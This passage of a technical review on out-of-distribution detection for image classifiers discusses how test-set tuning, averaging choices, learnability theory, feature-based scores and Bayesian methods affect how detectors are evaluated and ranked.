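*Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guglielmo and Masana, 2026) gives one reason why some detectors depend so heavily on the network. Methods that edit activations are sensitive to how those activations are distributed, and methods that rescale them can fail if the network hasn't first set negative values to zero. This fits Krumpl and colleagues' results for a version of ASH that rescales activations. It averages 0.690 on ImageNet with a ResNet-50, which sets negative values to zero, but 0.305 and 0.229 with two vision transformers, which don't.

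### How tuning lets the test set into the detector

Many detectors have settings that researchers must choose. ODIN, for example, has a softmax temperature and an amount by which it alters the image. If researchers try many settings and keep the one that works best on the OOD test set, the detector scores higher because of a choice that nobody could make without knowing which OOD images to expect.

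Tajwar and colleagues measured the effect by trying 44 combinations of settings for ODIN and 11 settings for Mahalanobis on each pair, then keeping the best. These are some of the AUROCs:

| Dataset pair | Training data | ODIN, fixed | ODIN, tuned | Mahalanobis, fixed | Mahalanobis, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 vs SVHN | All | 0.812 | 0.962 | 0.881 | 0.943 |
| CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 | All | 0.785 | 0.785 | 0.753 | 0.753 |
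| CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | A tenth | 0.555 | 0.935 | 0.897 | 0.934 |

Tuning puts ODIN ahead on both SVHN pairs, though only narrowly on the second. Tuning doesn't help on CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10, where ODIN works best with no image perturbation. Against SVHN, the best perturbation size for the CIFAR-100 network was 0.01 when it was trained on all the training data and 0.1 when it was trained on a tenth of it, and each value worked very poorly in the other case. This is hard to reconcile with Liang and colleagues' impression that the choice of tuning dataset hardly matters.

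The more settings a detector has, the more ways the choice of test set can affect it. The multi-layer version of Mahalanobis, for example, has a weight for each layer. When Krumpl and colleagues fitted these weights to one OOD dataset at a time, shallow layers got the most weight for some tissue images, middle layers for surgical videos and deeper layers for ImageNet. Even SSB-hard and NINCO, both near-OOD sets for ImageNet, led to different weights. This detector has the best medical average in the cross-domain table, at 0.984, but its average on ImageNet is 0.544.

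Researchers sometimes guard against this by fitting the detector to some images from an OOD dataset and testing it on others. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) points out that this split only rules out memorising individual images, because the detector can still learn what is typical of the dataset. The paper therefore held out whole OOD datasets. More elaborate ways of combining layers scored higher on the datasets used for fitting, but not on the held-out ones.

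The same study found no such inflation when researchers tuned a single constant on a benchmark's designated validation set. This is reassuring for OpenOOD v1.5, which takes its ImageNet validation images from OpenImage-O, one of its test sets. Zhang and colleagues did keep the validation classes separate from the test classes.

### How an average picks the winner

When each detector wins on some pairs, the overall winner depends on how researchers combine the results. With a tenth of the training data and no tuning, ODIN beats Mahalanobis on 13 of Tajwar and colleagues' 16 pairs. But their average AUROCs are almost equal (0.778 for ODIN and 0.776 for Mahalanobis) because Mahalanobis leads by about 0.3 on each of the two pairs that use SVHN as the OOD dataset. Leaving out only CIFAR-10 vs SVHN widens ODIN's lead to 0.793 against 0.768, while leaving out only CIFAR-100 vs LSUN puts Mahalanobis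 ahead, 0.794 to 0.784.

Adding easy test sets can also change the winner. Krumpl and colleagues average the near, far and extreme groups with equal weight, and their extreme group for ImageNet consists of MNIST and FashionMNIST. These are the AUROCs for a ResNet-50:

| Test sets | PRISM | MDS++ |
|---|---|---|
| Near: SSB-hard, NINCO | 0.761 | 0.809 |
| Far: iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | 0.943 | 0.923 |
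| Extreme: MNIST, FashionMNIST | 0.995 | 0.964 |
| Average of all three groups | 0.900 | 0.899 |
| Average of near and far only | 0.852 | 0.866 |

PRISM ranks first on ImageNet only because the average includes test sets of digits and clothes. Its overall lead across the three domains is much larger and doesn't depend on including them.

Ranking the detectors on each dataset and averaging the ranks avoids giving extra weight to pairs with large differences, but it treats a lead of 0.001 like a lead of 0.3. It can also order the detectors differently than average AUROC does. Among the detectors compared with PRISM, MDS++ has a higher average AUROC than the Gram-matrix detector, 0.891 to 0.867, but the Gram-matrix detector has a very slightly better average rank.

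### When the order does hold

Mukhoti and colleagues found that detectors ranked in the same order on generated near-OOD images as on the conventional test sets. This may not contradict these reversals, because nearly all of their detectors use only a classifier's outputs, while the largest reversals elsewhere involve detectors that use a network's features.

Krumpl and colleagues' results for ImageNet support this explanation. MSP, Max-Logit and the energy score all use the same logits, and they rank in that order, best first, on all seven test sets and with all three networks. The order is much less stable for detectors that use features. With the ResNet-50, relative Mahalanobis beats ordinary Mahalanobis on both near sets and loses on the other five.

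The order of the output-based scores still depends on the network. Mukhoti and colleagues found that Max-Logit beat MSP on every test set with a large vision transformer, while Krumpl and colleagues found the opposite with their networks. The order can also reverse by small margins between test sets. With a CIFAR-10 network, MSP beats the energy score by 0.010 against CIFAR-100 but trails it by 0.017 against MNIST.

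Comparing networks is different because a better classifier may improve results on many test sets at once. Zhang, Deng and Zheng tested four networks with MSP as the detector and CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset. The average FPR95 over 50 Gbench datasets fell from 73% for the least accurate network (91.1% accuracy) to 51% for the most accurate (95.7%). The networks ranked in the same order by accuracy and by average FPR95, though an average can hide reversals on individual datasets.

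## Can any fixed test set show that a model's uncertainty is trustworthy?

An average over 50 datasets varies less than a result on one, but a deployed model can still receive images unlike any of the 50, and adding more datasets doesn't fully solve this. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proved that without assumptions about which OOD data matter, no detector is guaranteed to do better than chance.

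### Every score misses something

The proof holds even if the detector has exact access to the training distribution $P$ and computes its score $\phi(x)$ in any way. It assumes only that different images share the same score over some range of scores that occurs with non-zero probability. Image detectors easily meet this condition, because they reduce thousands of pixel values to one number.

Suppose we replace each image drawn from $P$ with another image that has the same score, favouring some images over others. The new images follow a different distribution, $Q$, but their scores have the same distribution as before. The detector flags the same share of images from $Q$ as from $P$ at every threshold, so its AUROC is 0.5.

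Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath illustrate this with points drawn from a standard Gaussian in the plane. Each point's score is its log-density, which depends only on its distance from the centre. They move each point, keeping that distance fixed, until its two coordinates are equal. All the points then lie on one diagonal line, but their scores haven't changed, so neither the detector nor the typicality test, which also uses only the log-density, can distinguish them from ordinary samples.

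A detector that measured the difference between the two coordinates would catch all of these points, since a Gaussian sample practically never has two equal coordinates. But it would miss a shift that added 1,000 to both coordinates of every point, because the differences, and therefore the scores, would stay the same.

This example also meets OpenOOD's definition of OOD data, because the diagonal line holds all of the new distribution's probability and none of the Gaussian's. That definition therefore isn't strict enough to avoid the problem. A benchmark builder has to say which kinds of OOD data a test set represents, because a good result on it doesn't guarantee a good result on other kinds. However, the proof constructs the undetectable distributions to defeat one particular detector. It doesn't show that they occur in practice, and a real camera is unlikely to produce exactly those images.

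### When detection is learnable

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, looked for assumptions that would be enough. An algorithm $A$ sees a sample $S$ of $n$ ID examples and picks a rule from a set $H$. Detection is learnable if the rule's expected loss approaches the best possible in $H$ as $n$ grows:

$$\mathbb{E}_S\left[R_D(A(S)) - \inf_{h \in H} R_D(h)\right] \leq \epsilon(n), \qquad \epsilon(n) \to 0$$

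Here $R_D$ is the average loss on a mixture $D$ of ID and OOD images. The same bound $\epsilon(n)$ must hold for every mixture in a stated collection, so whether detection is learnable depends on the collection.

OOD detection isn't learnable for all possible mixtures of ID and OOD images, because the two can overlap. Suppose 20% of ID images and 50% of OOD images fall in a region where nobody can tell them apart. If 10% of the test images are OOD, accepting everything in that region as ID causes errors on 5% of all test images, and rejecting everything causes errors on 18%. If half of the test images are OOD, accepting causes 25% errors and rejecting causes 10%. The best rule depends on the share of OOD images, which a detector can't learn from ID training data.

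Ruling out overlap isn't enough either. Fang and colleagues proved this for sets of rules with limited flexibility (a finite VC dimension), if each image is flagged by at least one rule and there is no limit on how many images a rule can accept. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, proved it without those restrictions. Any finite training set could have come from infinitely many ID distributions, and an image that is ID under one may be OOD under another.

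Garov and Chaudhuri then added assumptions. In the middle column of the table, the number of training examples needed can depend on the pair of distributions, while in the last column one number must work for every pair.

| Assumption | Learnable if the number can vary | Learnable with one number |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | No | No |
| A gap wider than a fixed distance | Yes | Yes, if the ID data lie within a region of limited size |
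| No overlap, and smooth densities for all ID or all OOD distributions | Yes | Yes, with the same condition |
| No overlap, and a convex ID region | Not in two or more dimensions | Not in two or more dimensions |
| No overlap, a convex ID region and an ID density | Yes | No |

In the second row, every OOD image is more than a distance $\tau$ from every ID image, so a detector can accept anything within $\tau$ of a training image without accepting an OOD one. As the training set grows, fewer new ID images lie farther than $\tau$ from every training image, so the detector mistakenly rejects fewer of them. Fang and colleagues therefore conclude that far-OOD detection is learnable with a suitable set of rules. They warn that near-OOD detection may not be, since some near-OOD tasks may involve overlap, and they leave its theory as an open question.

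Theory is most favourable in the far-OOD setting, so a good result there gives little reason to expect success on near-OOD images. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed partly because the benchmarks have convenient properties.

These guarantees also describe what happens as the training set grows without limit. For fully connected networks and scores such as MSP, Fang and colleagues proved that a suitable network can learn detection without overlap between in-distribution and out-of-distribution data if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet that condition, since there are about $10^{7398}$ possible colour images of 32 × 32 pixels. But with unlimited training data, even a rule that accepts only images in its training set would eventually succeed. The guarantee is therefore almost no evidence of how well a detector trained on CIFAR-10's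 50,000 images will work.

Their result for a finite number of ID distributions is more useful to benchmark builders. In that case, if inputs are bounded, detection is learnable exactly when, for each ID distribution, a single rule comes close to the best possible result on the ID data and on every OOD distribution in the collection. Checking this condition requires specifying what the collection contains. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, 2024) adapts the theory to the usual evaluation metrics.

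### Unusual features and unsure predictions

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* raises a different objection to detectors built on a classifier trained only on ID data. They don't measure whether an image came from another distribution. Feature-based detectors measure whether the image's features are unusual, while MSP and similar scores measure whether the classifier is unsure which ID class to choose.

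A small network trained to separate CIFAR-10's cars from its trucks classified dogs as trucks with nearly the same confidence as it had on real trucks. Training a ResNet-18 on airplanes, cats and trucks did not require it to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat. It gave dogs much the same features as cats, and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of only 0.537 on the dogs.

A network that separates only two or three classes is easier to fool than one that separates 1,000, which has to learn more varied features. The paper therefore also reports results for a linear classifier trained on the features of both ImageNet and ImageNet-OOD images, to test how well the two can be separated with full knowledge of the OOD set. Even with features from a very large vision transformer pretrained on internet-scale data, the classifier's AUROC was below 0.95. The paper calls this error irreducible, which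 is too strong because a non-linear classifier might separate the same features better.

Much of the remaining error came from irrelevant features. In the paper, reducing the features to the number of principal components that worked best for a given OOD set raised the Mahalanobis score's AUROC by over 10 percentage points on average. But the best components for one OOD set didn't suit the others. With one vision transformer, the components chosen for ImageNet-OOD made Textures and iNaturalist harder to detect.

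Uncertainty about the class can also mislead, by being high for ID images or low for OOD images. Some ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so a good classifier should be unsure which one to name. When these photographs were the only ID data, the AUROC against ImageNet-OOD was only around 0.6. Classifiers were also as confident about the "striped" pictures in Textures as about ID images, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because many of those pictures show zebras, which are an ImageNet class.

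Training on OOD examples helps only if they resemble the OOD inputs the model receives later. In the paper, a network was trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of a third, OOD class. It learned to flag bottles and cans as OOD, but not hamsters and mice.

Still, a score that measures the wrong thing can be useful if it usually rises and falls with the right one. For example, the Mahalanobis score with a pretrained ViT rejected nearly three quarters of NINCO's images, and the paper accepts that broad pretraining generally helps. Its argument is good evidence that we can't rely on these detectors for every kind of unfamiliar image, but not that they are useless.

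### A worse density model can be a better detector

Generative models don't avoid the problem. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an image is OOD are

$$\frac{p(\text{OOD} \mid x)}{p(\text{ID} \mid x)} = \frac{p(x \mid \text{OOD})}{p(x \mid \text{ID})} \times \frac{p(\text{OOD})}{p(\text{ID})}$$

A model of the ID data gives only $p(x \mid \text{ID})$. Suppose that half of the training images show dogs from 1,000 breeds, the other half show cats from 10 breeds, and breeds are equally common within each animal. A perfect model assigns each cat breed 100 times the probability of each dog breed, so it gives dogs a more suspicious score than cats, which doesn't help someone who wants to detect other animals.

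*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* modelled the ResNet-50 features of each ImageNet class as a Gaussian, with one covariance matrix shared by all classes, as the Mahalanobis score does. It then moved the covariance step by step towards the identity matrix, which treats all features as independent and equally variable. This steadily improved the model's AUROC for separating ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD, even though its fit to ImageNet steadily worsened.

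Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath had already shown that a poor model can detect out-of-distribution images better than a perfect one. They treated a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 as the true distribution, generated 40,000 images from it, and trained a second Glow on those images for only 50 epochs. The second model fitted the generated images worse than the true model (3.67 bits per dimension against 3.45), but its AUROC with CelebA as the out-of-distribution set was higher (0.98 against 0.96).

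A one-dimensional example from the first of these papers helps to explain such results. The ID data have a standard normal distribution, and the OOD data have the same distribution shifted to centre on 2. The correct model flags points far from 0 on either side, which gives an AUROC of about 0.855. A model centred very far to the left flags only points far to the right. It fits the ID data very poorly but has a higher AUROC, about 0.921.

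If the OOD data are centred on −2 instead, the correct model still scores 0.855, while the wrong one scores 0.079. The wrong model did better before only because the OOD data happened to lie on the right. The result of the experiment with ImageNet features may have a similar explanation, which a single OOD set can't rule out.

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath blame detection failures on errors in the model. They think it reasonable to assume that CIFAR-10 and SVHN don't overlap, in which case a perfect model of CIFAR-10 would give SVHN's house numbers zero density and detect all of them. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* argues instead that modelling the ID data is the wrong goal. The assumption that the datasets don't overlap would settle the disagreement for this pair, but Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath concede that nobody can test it.

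Tests on ID data can't show that a model's uncertainty is trustworthy either. Suppose the ID distribution consists of a million equally likely images, and a model moves 0.01% of the probability evenly from them to 100 OOD images. Each OOD image is now slightly more likely than any ID image, so the detector ranks all 100 wrongly. But the average log-likelihood of the ID images falls only from −13.8155 to −13.8156.

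### Should exact Bayesian inference detect OOD images?

Researchers also use OOD test sets to evaluate Bayesian neural networks. These networks keep a probability distribution, called the posterior, over all possible settings of the weights instead of choosing one setting. Networks drawn from the posterior should agree about familiar images, and researchers hope they disagree about unfamiliar ones. For ordinary networks, the posterior is too complicated to compute exactly, so researchers approximate it and often check the approximation on an OOD dataset.

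*Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?* (Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe, 2021) objects that this practice gives the false impression that the exact posterior would detect OOD data well. Suppose there are only two possible models, which give different answers for every input. Once there is enough data to tell which one is right, exact inference discards the other. The posterior then contains no disagreement that could be used to detect OOD inputs, even those far from the training data.

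For real networks, the result depends on the prior, the assumptions made before seeing any data. An infinitely wide Bayesian network is equivalent to a Gaussian process, for which exact inference is possible. Its uncertainty at a new input $x_*$ is

$$\sigma^2(x_*) = k(x_*, x_*) - \sum_i \beta_i(x_*)\,k(x_*, x_i)$$

where $k$ is a measure of similarity between inputs, the $x_i$ are the training inputs and the $\beta_i$ are weights. With the common RBF kernel, similarity depends only on distance. The first term is then constant and the second fades away from the training data, so uncertainty is high there. For a network with the usual ReLU activations, the first term varies and $k$ doesn't behave like a measure of distance. Nothing then ensures that uncertainty rises away from the data.

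Choosing the prior that detects OOD data best can produce a worse predictor. *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (D'Angelo and Henning, 2021) compares priors on data from a repeating wave. A prior that assumed repetition had a test error of 0.014, compared with 0.029 for the RBF prior. It also gave confident predictions beyond the range of the data. This confidence was justified because the wave continued there, but it made the model's uncertainty useless for detecting OOD inputs.

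Disagreement also shrinks as the training set grows, because fewer models remain plausible. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* found that a classifier with a Bayesian final layer got worse at detection with more training data, until it was about as good as an ordinary classifier. Consistent with this, *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (Raina and Schmah, 2025) found that Bayesian scores beat the corresponding ordinary ones with at most 5,000 training images from MNIST or CIFAR-10.

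An OOD test set is therefore a poor way to judge how closely a method approximates the posterior. In *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, Laurent, Aldea and Franchi (2023) instead compare weight distributions directly. They estimate the posterior from 1,000 trained networks, then measure the distance between that estimate and 100 samples from each method.

A model's ability to flag images from another dataset also doesn't show whether its uncertainty values mean anything, since a picture of a house number has no correct class probabilities to compare them with. Van Amersfoort and colleagues used the standard dataset pairs while conceding that these can't represent some important cases. That choice is sensible, as long as readers don't take a high AUROC as evidence about those cases.

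D'Angelo and Henning suggest a test that needs no OOD dataset. It generates inputs about which the model is very certain and checks whether they resemble the training data. If they don't, the model is confident about inputs unlike those it was trained on. This could find failures on inputs that nobody thought to include in a test set, but the demonstration used simple, low-dimensional data, and searching the space of all images is much harder.

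### Judging a detector by the classifier's mistakes

Failure detection avoids the question of which images are OOD, because the detector only has to reject the classifier's mistakes. In 2023, Averly and Chao proposed a model-specific evaluation of this kind, which covers mistakes made for any reason. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) uses a similar criterion, rejecting predictions that don't match what a person would expect. It tested 45 classifiers on eight test sets and found that the simple baseline matched or beat newer methods. MSP also did well at finding mistakes on ImageNet-R and Places365, which is consistent with this finding.

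The evaluation doesn't have to favour scores based on confidence. In *Understanding Classifier Mistakes with Generative Models*, Shao, Song and Ermon (2020) built a generative model of a classifier's features and found that mistakes tend to occur where the features have low probability. They used low feature probability to detect mistakes on ordinary test images, images altered to fool the classifier, and OOD images.

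However, the result still depends on which test images the researchers choose, and now also on how many of each kind. A classifier is always wrong about a class it has never learned, so every such image joins the classifier's ordinary mistakes in the group to reject. Suppose a classifier makes 100 mistakes on 1,000 ID images, and two detectors have these AUROCs for separating its correct answers from each kind of error:

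| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Against the 100 ID mistakes | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Against images of unknown classes | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Both, with 50 images of unknown classes | 0.867 | 0.767 |
| Both, with 1,000 images of unknown classes | 0.809 | 0.882 |

Detector A scores higher when the test set has 50 unknown images, but detector B scores higher when it has 1,000. Ordinary OOD detection avoids this problem because adding more OOD images of the same kind doesn't change the expected AUROC. A fair evaluation based on the classifier's mistakes needs either a realistic estimate of how often each kind of error will occur or separate results for each kind.

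Improving the classifier can also make the detector look worse. If a better network stops making obvious mistakes, the remaining ones are harder to detect, so the detector's AUROC may fall even though the whole system makes fewer errors. Researchers therefore also need to report the classifier's accuracy or the share of accepted answers that are wrong.

This approach also penalises a detector for flagging unfamiliar inputs that the classifier gets right. If a hospital installs a new scanner and the classifier labels the first hundred scans correctly, the hospital might still want a warning that the scans are unfamiliar, because a hundred correct answers are weak evidence that the classifier will recognise rare diseases none of those patients had.
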